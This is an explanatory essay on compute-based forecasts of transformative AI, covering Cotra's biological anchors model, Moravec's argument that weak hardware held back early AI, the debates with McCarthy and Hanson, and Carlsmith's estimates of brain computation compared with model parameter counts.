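# Compute-based forecasts of transformative AI and the weakness of early AI systems

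## What these forecasts claim and what they must explain

Compute-based forecasts of transformative AI estimate when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to produce such a system, then project when a company or government could pay for it. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report usually called Bio Anchors. Ajeya Cotra wrote it as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

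Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained Cotra's report to lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) and defended its use. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model that allows for AI speeding up AI research, as Scott Alexander recounts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

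The term "transformative AI" also comes from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many readers thought this meant the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, tried to correct them by charting six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. He had in mind a change as large as the one that followed the industrial revolution, which on those charts is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the scientific revolution and both world wars.

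In an interview with Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from roughly 3 percent to roughly 32 percent. Karnofsky focused more narrowly on AI that can automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology, which he thought would be enough to bring about the larger change.

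All of these definitions identify transformative AI by its effects, so forecasters don't have to settle whether the machine has feelings or whether it will be one program or thousands. Cotra conceded that this approach lacks concreteness, because nobody can tell that a piece of software qualifies just by looking at it. The growth test also excludes a technology that radically changes politics or war while the economy grows at its usual rate.

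### Training a model and running it

A programmer can write exact instructions for finding a name in a database, but it is much harder to write them for telling a dog from a cat in a photograph. Karnofsky uses this second task to explain the alternative, which is to train a neural network. The network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. At first the parameters have random values, so the network guesses at random. During training, engineers feed it a million photographs, each labeled "dog" or "cat", and after each guess an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely on similar pictures. After training, the engineers can use the network on new photographs without changing the parameters.

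Both stages take compute, or calculation, which is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Cotra notes that in a simple network, each parameter accounts for about one multiplication and one addition each time the network processes an input. If the dog-and-cat network has a million parameters, sorting one photograph takes about two million FLOP. Training on a million photographs takes at least two trillion FLOP, plus the operations needed to adjust the parameters. If a phone later sorts one photograph per second, it needs two million FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Training compute is therefore a total, measured in FLOP, while runtime compute is a rate, measured in FLOP/s.

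Training a large model takes far more compute than running it for a short time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, and Alexander puts its training at about 10^23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros; each extra zero is one "order of magnitude"). Running GPT-3 takes two FLOP per parameter, or about 350 billion FLOP, for each word or word fragment. At four words per second, roughly the speed at which people read, it would have to run for more than two thousand years to use as much compute as its training did.

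Older forecasts of machine intelligence mostly left that gap out. Cotra told Filan that writers of the 1990s, including Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky, estimated the brain's computing power, followed the falling price of computers, and expected human-level AI once a machine as powerful as a brain cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. They tended to predict dates between 2010 and 2030. She thought this was too early, because having a computer fast enough to run the brain's program doesn't give you the program. Training is a way of searching for it, and the search can take vastly more computation than running the result. She regarded her report as the first thorough public attempt to estimate how much computation the search would take.

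### From compute to a date

Cotra's model and its successors use the same three-step argument. The forecaster estimates how much compute it takes to train transformative AI, projects how much compute a developer will be able to afford in each future year, and finds the first year in which a developer can afford enough.

The computation required is hard to estimate, because nobody had trained such a system when Cotra wrote. She therefore imagined a single "transformative model" that would change the world on the required scale if many copies of it went to work. She took the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, and combined this with data on how much computation it had taken to train existing neural networks. She made the comparison in several ways. One counts the computation in a single human childhood, another counts the computation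 in the nervous systems of all our ancestors, and the versions to which she gave most weight start from the size of the brain and estimate the computation needed to train a network on that scale. Together, the estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude. As an example of the demanding end, Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain, on tasks where a single attempt takes days, weeks or months of thinking, would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world.

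Three trends bring such a figure closer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a summary of Cotra's report in 2022, lists them as cheaper computation, a greater willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same performance with fewer FLOP. Modellers can treat algorithmic progress as either a reduction in the compute required or an increase in the compute available. Cotra stated her requirement in terms of 2020 methods and let it shrink as methods improved. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which bases its requirement on the measured behaviour of neural networks rather than on brains, takes the FLOP that money can buy and adjusts that figure for better algorithms to get "effective compute". Halving the requirement moves the forecast date by the same amount as doubling effective compute.

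Reading off the date is then simple arithmetic. If developers can afford C today, the requirement is R, and affordable effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude per year, the wait in years is

log₁₀(R / C) ÷ g.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers can afford 10^24 FLOP, transformative AI needs 10^30, and effective compute grows tenfold every three years. Closing that gap of six orders of magnitude would take 18 years. If the estimated requirement were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date would move by nine years. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure about the requirement and still say something about whether transformative AI will arrive this century. A mistake about the growth rate matters more than it seems to, because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait.

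Every input is uncertain, so the forecast gives a probability for each year. Cotra calculated when the compute to train one transformative model becomes affordable, and used that as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. She told Filan that this date could be too late, because many specialised systems might together transform the economy before anyone can train a single general one, or too early, because suitable data and training environments might be missing when the compute is available. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky said that transformative AI almost certainly won't come about in the way the model describes. He still valued the model because it limits which views about timelines are reasonable. He thought it would be odd to be very confident that transformative AI won't arrive by a year in which even extravagant training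 runs are affordable.

### Karnofsky's puzzle

Any forecast that transformative AI is within reach must account for AI's record so far, which was poor for a long time. In 2021, Karnofsky described the difficulty as three claims that must all be true: AI systems of a decade earlier were not very impressive at all; the systems of his day could do many impressive things but still felt far short of people; and transformative AI could easily arrive within the next few decades, or even the next 15 years.

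The first two claims are observations, and they seem to tell against the third. If ten years of work had carried the field from feeble to clever but unreliable, a sensible onlooker might suppose that science and industry would remain in human hands for a very long time. (The second claim has since dated. Alexander, drawing on measurements by the testing organisation METR, has the leading systems of 2026 doing tasks that take people hours and coming close to tasks that take a day. The "weak" AI of the puzzle is the AI of earlier decades.)

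The onlooker is in effect plotting how impressive AI has been over time and extending the line. Cotra calls this "subjective impressiveness extrapolation" and objects that nobody can agree on what the vertical axis measures. She had heard one person say that AI had automated a tenth of a percent of jobs, so full automation was a thousand years away. Others, looking at the same systems, told her that machines had already solved vision, hearing, language and motor control, and that putting the pieces together would take a couple of years.

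They disagreed because they had different sequences of AI progress in mind. In one, AI takes over a growing share of jobs. In another, it matches a bee, then a fish, a bird and a primate. In a third, it behaves like a baby, then a toddler, then a first-grader. A system on par with a small mammal would be well along the second sequence but near the start of the first, since it would hold no jobs. Actual progress has not fit any of these sequences well. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before any program could reliably tell a dog from a cat.

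Compute gives forecasters a measurable quantity to track. It also resolves the puzzle if transformative ability needs some minimum of compute and the compute that developers can afford grows exponentially. With the invented numbers used earlier, developers can afford one thousandth of the required compute nine years before they reach the threshold, and a tenth of it three years before. Researchers would therefore have only a small fraction of the necessary compute for nearly the whole history of the field, and their systems could look hopeless at science until the last few years, even though compute had grown at a constant rate throughout.

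Karnofsky fitted the real history to this picture by comparing models with brains. On the estimates he took from Cotra, a large AI model before 2020 was about the size of a honeybee's brain, while GPT-3 was a little smaller than a mouse's and less than one percent of a human's. Nobody should expect a honeybee to be impressive, which takes care of the first claim. A model near the size of a mouse brain, trained on a great deal of human text, might well do some things strikingly and fall far short overall. And a further hundredfold to thousandfold growth in size would bring models into the human range, which is a lot, but not out of the question for a quantity that had been growing by leaps. (Training compute has further to climb than size does, because a bigger model needs more examples as well as more calculation for each one.)

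Filan asked Cotra whether this was false precision, and why a comparison with biology should narrow the date if the record of AI itself leaves it wide open. She answered that people who extrapolate impressiveness are in practice more confident than she is, because each picks one scale of impressiveness and ignores the others. Her own uncertainty ran from about 10 years to about 80, and she did not think an honest forecaster had to spread it evenly from one year to a thousand. That seems right, but much of the old dispute remains in the estimate of required compute, because the forecaster must still decide whether producing transformative AI is more like rerunning a childhood or rerunning evolution. Cotra said most of the criticism she received was about this choice.

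A second reason for care is that a threshold explains early weakness a little too easily, because someone who believes in it can blame any failure on a shortage of compute. Karnofsky claimed only that the framework shows how his three statements could all be true, and being compatible with the facts does not confirm it. He did name observations that would count for or against it. If AI models turn out more capable than the animals whose brains they supposedly match in size, the forecast probably overstates how large a transformative model must be, and if they turn out less capable, it probably understates it. Tasks that no amount of trial and error can teach would be a more serious problem for the forecast, since more compute would not help with them.

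## Why AI looked weak from 1960 to 1990: the hardware explanation

Moravec's explanation of AI's early weakness is easier to check than a general claim that computers were below some threshold, because he named the computers that AI researchers used and gave their speeds and prices. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers. According to Moravec, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the computer running a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he thought was barely enough to match an insect.

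### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, commonly the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government kept paying for AI research in case it suddenly succeeded, but it now funded only medium-sized machines costing a few million dollars. Military funding shrank as the Vietnam War ended, and researchers used the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS, for almost all of the 1970s. Funding grew in the early 1980s, but many more groups shared it, and many of them bought a Vax, which cost $100,000 and ran at 1 MIPS. A few years later, researchers were delighted to get their own Sun-3 workstations because they no longer had to wait for a shared machine. A Sun-3 cost about $10,000 and also ran at about 1 MIPS.

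For thirty years, AI researchers used progress in computing to get cheaper computers and more of them. In the book chapter *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) writes that the price of a typical AI computer fell from $10 million in the mid-1960s to a few thousand dollars by the 1990s. The nuclear weapons laboratories, by contrast, began with supercomputers much like those of the early AI centres but kept replacing them with faster ones.

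By 1990 a personal computer with 1 MIPS cost $1,000, and buyers had little reason to go cheaper, so further improvements went into speed. Moravec (2000) records in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that AI programs had 30 MIPS by 1994, 500 by 1998 and 1,000 in 2000. In the same decade computers began to read print and transcribe speech, and robot vehicles drove themselves most of the way across countries. In 1980 a robot called the Stanford Cart, controlled by a computer of about 1 MIPS, took five hours to cover 30 metres of obstacle course, steering by a few dozen points it had located in the room. Twenty years later, Moravec's program used about the same number of camera views to build a nearly photographic 3D map on a 1,000 MIPS desktop machine.

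The timing fits the hardware explanation, but programmers also changed their methods in the 1990s. In Moravec's history of text recognition, programs running at around 10 MIPS relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec thought the extra speed made learning worthwhile. This is plausible, but hardware and methods improved in the same decade, so the history can't show how much each contributed.

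### Whose computer sets the pace?

Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, asked in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) whether AI progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the fastest one that any researcher can get. If it depends on the median, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a fast machine before 1990, but Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a supercomputer built from thousands of small processors.

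A handful of AI laboratories owned a CM-2, a parallel computer with 4,096 processors linked in a grid. Moravec spent a sabbatical in 1992 at the company that made it, and rewrote his robot-mapping program for the machine in half a dozen ways. The program had to line up two separate grids repeatedly, and the processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation gave him 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have done the same job with much less trouble. He reported that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use. AI researchers could not afford real supercomputers, because all the money spent on AI over decades would not have been enough to buy and run one.

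On Hanson's suggestion of firing researchers, Moravec said that giving the equipment of 99 percent of AI sites to the other 1 percent would multiply each remaining site's computing power by a hundred. That equaled about seven years of hardware growth at 1990s rates, but he thought the political fallout would cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would still give each of them ten times as much, so by Moravec's logic progress should still speed up.

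Moravec then built a small model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with one workstation each must wait for a millionfold improvement, which takes 20 doublings, so they succeed in year 20. If the funder fires half of them and doubles the computing power of the others, AI arrives in year 19. Firing seven-eighths gives each survivor eight times the power and brings the date to year 17. With only ten researchers left, each using a $10 million supercomputer, AI arrives in year 14. (These figures assume that nobody spends the saved salaries on computers, so the model understates what firing people would buy.)

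He didn't believe the last result. Ten people could not do enough trial and error in 14 years, he wrote, because many discoveries depend on luck, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". If so, the number of researchers matters as well as the speed of their machines, and the model has no term for it. Hanson said it needed what economists call a production function, here a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers can carry out per year on machines of a given speed. If extra researchers always helped in proportion to their number, he added, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

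Neither man supplied the formula. Four days before he sent the model, Moravec had conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody suddenly gave a few researchers enormous computers, but he maintained that computing power was "the pacing factor" under the conditions of 1998. This claim is more modest than the one in his paper and easier to defend.

### From the retina to the brain

To judge whether 1 MIPS was too little, Moravec estimated how much computing power would be enough. He based the estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood its function well and robotics programmers had already written programs that did similar work.

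The retina sends signals down the optic nerve through about a million fibres. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, indicating an edge or some movement there, and the retina handles about ten complete images per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The equivalent computing power is therefore

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

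The human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain. By this estimate, AI researchers had worked for thirty years with a hundred-millionth of the computing power they needed.

Moravec's calculation starts from what the retina achieves, so it doesn't depend on knowing how neurons work. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, suggested that tiny tubes inside each neuron also compute and that Moravec should raise his figure at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that if the retina's neurons contain such machinery, it already contributes to the edge and movement detection he had counted.

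Multiplying by 100,000 is much harder to justify, and Anders Sandberg criticised it in the same commentary. He pointed out that the retina is flat and highly optimised, so it may not represent the rest of the brain. He also thought neuron counts were a better guide than volume, and concluded that 100 million MIPS could be 10 to 100 times too low. But by his counts the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which implies 1 to 10 million MIPS and would make Moravec's figure 10 to 100 times too high. Sandberg's second calculation does support his conclusion. He supposed that the cortex contains about 100 million columns of neurons, joined by 10^14 links that each carry 100 signals per second. If handling one signal takes one instruction, the total is 10 billion MIPS, 100 times Moravec's estimate.

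Moravec defended scaling by volume on the grounds that evolution can build two small neurons or one large one with the same energy and material, so a neuron doesn't represent a fixed amount of computation. He also objected to counting signals, because he thought the result of a computation matters, not the amount of switching used to produce it. But he granted that the retina might be more or less computationally dense than average brain tissue, which would make his estimate too high or too low. Later researchers have estimated the brain's computation in other ways. The dispute had a limited effect on Moravec's forecast, because if computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years.

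Moravec used the same conversion to place animals and robots on a common scale. The first entries in the table below describe machines that existed in 2000, when he was writing, and the rest are his forecasts.

| Computing power | Animal | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| about 10 MIPS | middling insect or tiniest fish | Early 1990s: maps corridors in two dimensions |
| 1,000 MIPS | guppy | 2000: maps rooms in three dimensions |
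| 5,000 MIPS | lizard | By 2010: can be programmed for almost any simple chore |
| 100,000 MIPS | mouse | Learns from success and failure on the job |
| 5 million MIPS | monkey | Learns quickly by rehearsing in a simulation |
| 100 million MIPS | human | Reasons abstractly about the world |

Moravec extended the parallel back to machines with hardly any computing power. He thought the light-seeking "tortoises" that the psychologist William Grey Walter built around 1950 behaved like bacteria, and that the Stanford Cart of 1980 performed like a slug. These comparisons would be good evidence if somebody had measured the abilities of the robots and the animals independently, but Moravec judged both by eye, already knowing how fast the computers were.

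### Why few researchers felt short of power

Most AI researchers of the period didn't think their machines were too slow. Moravec argued that they were misled by how well computers did arithmetic. A computer does arithmetic with as few switches as possible, while a person uses tens of billions of neurons, which evolved for seeing and moving, to handle about one digit a second. Early computers could therefore replace thousands of clerks, which made them look like giant brains. Moravec imagined an engineer rewiring the human brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations per second. That brain would calculate about a million times faster than an early computer, so nobody would have thought the two were equal.

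Vision researchers realized sooner that their hardware was inadequate. On a 1 MIPS machine, a single image filled the memory, and serious analysis of it took hours. In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that the belief in sufficient hardware could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing".

Hans Moravec had argued since he was a student at Stanford that weak hardware was holding AI back. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, estimated that the human visual system had about a million times the computing power of the laboratory's PDP-10. He called this gap a major reason for disappointing progress and compared AI to aviation: "With enough power anything will fly." His adviser, John McCarthy, was the leading proponent of the opposing view. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*,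 doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster. He also thought that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough, although he allowed that the shortest path might include a millionfold increase in power.

One of McCarthy's comments is hard to answer. He argued that if computer vision lacked only speed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it slowly, on one picture. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a picture of a million points, and the visual system applies about a thousand such operations. A PDP-10 could therefore process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and McCarthy observed that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

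Between 1960 and 1990, nobody had a program that would have produced strong AI on faster hardware. The best defence of the hardware explanation is that slow machines also make it hard to find the program. A researcher who waits two days for each result can try very few ideas, and Moravec wrote in a 1976 essay that more power would let people compare competing schemes by experiment. But this defence changes the explanation, because researchers then need computing power for the search as well as for the finished system.

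Moravec's examples of progress keeping up with hardware were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson said many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they seemed to need fast computers. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, meaning facts about the world that somebody would have to write in. If they were right, faster machines would have helped them little, and Moravec had drawn his evidence from the fields where speed was bound to matter.

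Moravec replied that McCarthy and the other pioneers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He said that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge, Moravec gave no direct answer and put his hopes in a commercial robot industry. Another commenter, the Polish researcher Włodzisław Duch, recalled that the Fifth Generation project had promised machines that could make huge numbers of logical inferences per second, and that not much had come of it.

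Later developments support Moravec here, for a reason he only partly saw. Training a neural network turns data and computation into stored knowledge, so a field that lacks knowledge may also lack computing power. GPT-3, for example, learned its facts from text rather than from manual entry. Progress in computer vision also depended on suitable hardware. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* reports that the ideas behind modern neural networks were largely in place by the 1980s, but that object recognition improved abruptly only around 2012, after researchers had begun to use graphics processors. The essay otherwise criticizes Moravec. It disputes his rule that reasoning is easy for computers and perception is hard, because the reasoning programs he admired worked only in closed worlds such as chess or stacking blocks. If so, early AI was weak at reasoning too, and arithmetic misled people even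 more than he thought.

### Chess, the field that had fast computers

If slow machines held AI back, a field with fast machines should have done better. Chess was the most visible exception to the plateau. Computer companies including IBM, Cray and Intel lent their best machines to chess programmers because a winning program brought free advertising worth millions of dollars. Over forty years, chess programs went from playing at beginner level to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew by a factor of ten million.

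Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the connection between computing power and performance. Among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the programs' strength. They also studied oil exploration, another field that Moravec had named as an exception. At BP, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of successful wells, after adjusting for easy wells running out. The effect varied widely between companies.

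These are correlations, and chess programmers improved their methods over the same decades, so better software probably explains some of the progress attributed to hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) compared old and new programs, and its results suggest how much the methods improved. A modern program, Stockfish 8, reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 1994 desktop computer. That is roughly one forty-thousandth of the 3 million MIPS that Moravec estimated as the equivalent for IBM's Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov. He based his estimate on the 200 million positions that Deep Blue examined per second and the 16,000 or so instructions that an ordinary program spends on each position.

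This weakens one of his arguments for the brain estimate. Deep Blue had a thirtieth of the computing power that he attributed to a human brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He had no independent evidence for that fraction. Using Stockfish instead of Deep Blue, the fraction would be about one part in 1.5 million, which could also be called plausible, since brains did not evolve to play chess. The case that hardware set the pace of progress is weakened less, because nobody had Stockfish 8 in 1994 and chess programmers of the time could greatly improve their existing programs' play by buying faster hardware.

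### How the dates held up

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reviews Moravec's own forecasts. In 1974 he estimated the brain's speed at a trillion operations per second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine that fast in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s, with no such programme in sight, he thought a suitable supercomputer could exist in about 20 years if AI received the resources of the weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he made his first estimate based on the retina, scaling up to the whole brain by neuron count. The result was 10 trillion operations per second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, which raised the estimate to 100 trillion.

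In his 1998 paper, Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s, and home computers before 2030. By 2004 he expected a $1,000 machine to have it by about 2030. His estimate of the computing power required had grown a hundredfold in 25 years, but his predicted date had hardly moved since the mid-1980s because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected. His early forecasts failed, though each was conditional on a large research effort that never took place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later used Moravec's record as an argument against forecasts of this type.

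The forecast for cheap hardware looks accurate. A contributor to Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* (2009) noted that graphics processors already offered a couple of trillion operations per second for about $500, sooner than he had expected. At that price, $1,000 bought about 4 trillion, and the forecast required 25 times more. If prices then halved every two years, the $1,000 machine would have arrived around 2018, and if they halved every three years, around 2023. Moravec's trouble with the CM-2 is a reminder, however, that operations on a graphics processor are not equivalent to instructions on an ordinary computer. Samuel Albanie, a former computer vision researcher whose essay is excerpted in New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), thinks the 1998 paper has aged very well. He came to share its view in 2021, when a simple system with far more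 training compute beat the elaborate designs he had spent months on. The blogger agrees that enough compute is necessary but doubts that more of it will overcome the limits of language models.

Moravec was less accurate about what robots would do with the hardware. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to make reptile-like robots possible. AI researchers got roughly that increase, but in 2000 he rated the best robots at the level of guppies and postponed lizard-level robots to 2010. By the end of 2010, there was still no general-purpose robot that could do almost any simple chore.

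### Why he left out the cost of training

All these dates refer to when a cheap computer could *run* a human-level program. Moravec knew that producing the program would take additional computation. His 1998 paper describes large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the one in a robot, that would process the training data and condense the results into settings for the factory to copy into every robot.

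Training looks cheap when its result can be copied into many robots. Suppose each robot has a human-level computer costing $1,000, and the factory's machine is a thousand times as powerful and costs a thousand times as much, or $1 million. Spread over a million robots, the machine adds a dollar to the price of each. Moravec didn't calculate the training compute, but his figures imply an amount. A machine doing 10^17 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, about thirty times Alexander's figure for training GPT-3. Moravec gave no reason to think a year on such a machine would be enough to train a human-level mind, and the factor of a thousand was a passing guess.

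He also expected people to do most of the search for the right programs. By his estimate, evolution had produced intelligence in no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", and engineers had already repeated much of that work. He thought they could do the rest in small steps, with revenue from each improved robot funding the next. The search would then cost a growing industry decades of salaries, and computers would become cheap enough in the meantime.

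Moravec's economic argument supported the same conclusion. He thought human-level machines would make sense only when they cost less than people, and that no one would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person. David Villa, another commentator, asked why someone wouldn't spend the money just to prove it could be done, or to get a machine that could help design better ones. Moravec answered that it would really cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that nobody with that kind of money saw enough need for it. Given how fast computers were improving, he was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

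## Comparing AI models with animal brains

Moravec scaled up from the retina alone, so his estimate could have been far off if the retina is not typical of brain tissue. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared the results of several methods and consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to do any cognitive task the human brain can do, given the right software. Cotra drew on his work to estimate how large a transformative model would have to be.

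### How much computation is enough?

Neurons don't do decimal arithmetic, so it's unclear what the "FLOP/s of a brain" would mean. In a summary of his report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith explains his approach with a bridge analogy. If the only bridge across a river is steel, you could still work out how many bricks you would need to build one that does the same job, even though no number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel bridge. That many bricks would be enough, though a better design might need fewer. Carlsmith wanted a number of FLOP/s that would be enough, in the same sense, to match the brain. He assumed that the computer also has adequate memory and can move data fast enough, which real computers often can't.

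He put most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to imitate the signals that brain cells send one another. A cell contributes to what the brain does through its signals, so a program that reproduces them can leave out most of the chemistry inside the cell. Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons at junctions called synapses. A human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith thought the average neuron most plausibly fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, so the total traffic is

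10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second.

A simple model needs about one FLOP to calculate how a signal affects the neuron that receives it. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case real synapses are more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A simulation also has to calculate when each neuron fires. He allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for that, which also gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. His central figure of 10^15 is the midpoint of this range in orders of magnitude.

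This leaves out learning, which changes the synapses over time, and many other mechanisms, such as slower chemical signals and local electric fields. Carlsmith thought learning would probably fit within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. He allowed that the other mechanisms might matter, but argued that imitating them shouldn't add much to the total because they are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary spikes.

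The range could still be wrong in either direction. Neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving, so nobody knows how much detail a good imitation needs. One research group trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and Carlsmith notes that a brain full of such networks could need about 10^21 FLOP/s. The true number could also be lower than the range, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower number stronger, but warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned that way.

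Carlsmith checked the range against programs that do part of the brain's work. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP to sort one photograph into one of 1,000 categories. People recognise about ten images per second, a rate at which the program needs 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumed that a program as good as a person would need 100 times more compute, and that people use 1 percent of the visual cortex for this task, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. Scaling up gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This agrees well with the mechanistic method, but the agreement is weak evidence because Carlsmith called his inputs "very made-up".

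Moravec's estimate of the retina's computation counted only the detection of edges and movement, but the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treated this as only weak evidence that his own range is too low, because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

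Physics puts a rough ceiling on the computing power needed to match the brain. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so even an ideal computer with that power supply could do only about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The ceiling wouldn't strictly apply if the brain avoids erasing information, but Carlsmith still put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent.

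Other people's estimates vary much more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists figures of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and one of less than 10^15 from Eric Drexler. Much of this gap exists because they asked different questions. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the compute needed to emulate a particular brain at various levels of detail, while Drexler compared narrow AI programs with the brain regions that do similar tasks. Drexler's question is the relevant one for forecasting AI, since a transformative model can do the same work as a brain without emulating one.

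### Counting connections

A simpler way to compare a neural network with a brain is to count connections. A parameter usually sets how strongly one unit in the network affects another, which is roughly what a synapse does between two neurons. Cotra's method treats one parameter as one synapse, so a human brain with 100 trillion synapses corresponds to a model with 100 trillion parameters.

The table puts some animals and models on this scale. Mistral Large 4, a language model from 2026, appears twice because it is a "mixture of experts", which means it contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each word.

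| Brain or model | Synapses or parameters | Share of the human figure |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | about 10^9 | 0.001% |
| Mistral Large 4, parameters active for each word | 4.9 × 10^10 | 0.05% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.75 × 10^11 | 0.2% |
| Mouse | about 10^12 | 1% |
| Mistral Large 4, all parameters | 1.05 × 10^12 | 1% |
| Human | about 10^14 | 100% |

On this scale, Cotra's framework implied in 2020 that AI models should be somewhat above bees in general ability and well below mice. The largest language model before GPT-3 was Microsoft's Turing NLG, from February 2020. It had 17 billion parameters, which is 17 times the number of synapses in a bee's brain but less than a fiftieth of the number in a mouse's. GPT-3 had about a sixth as many parameters as a mouse has synapses.

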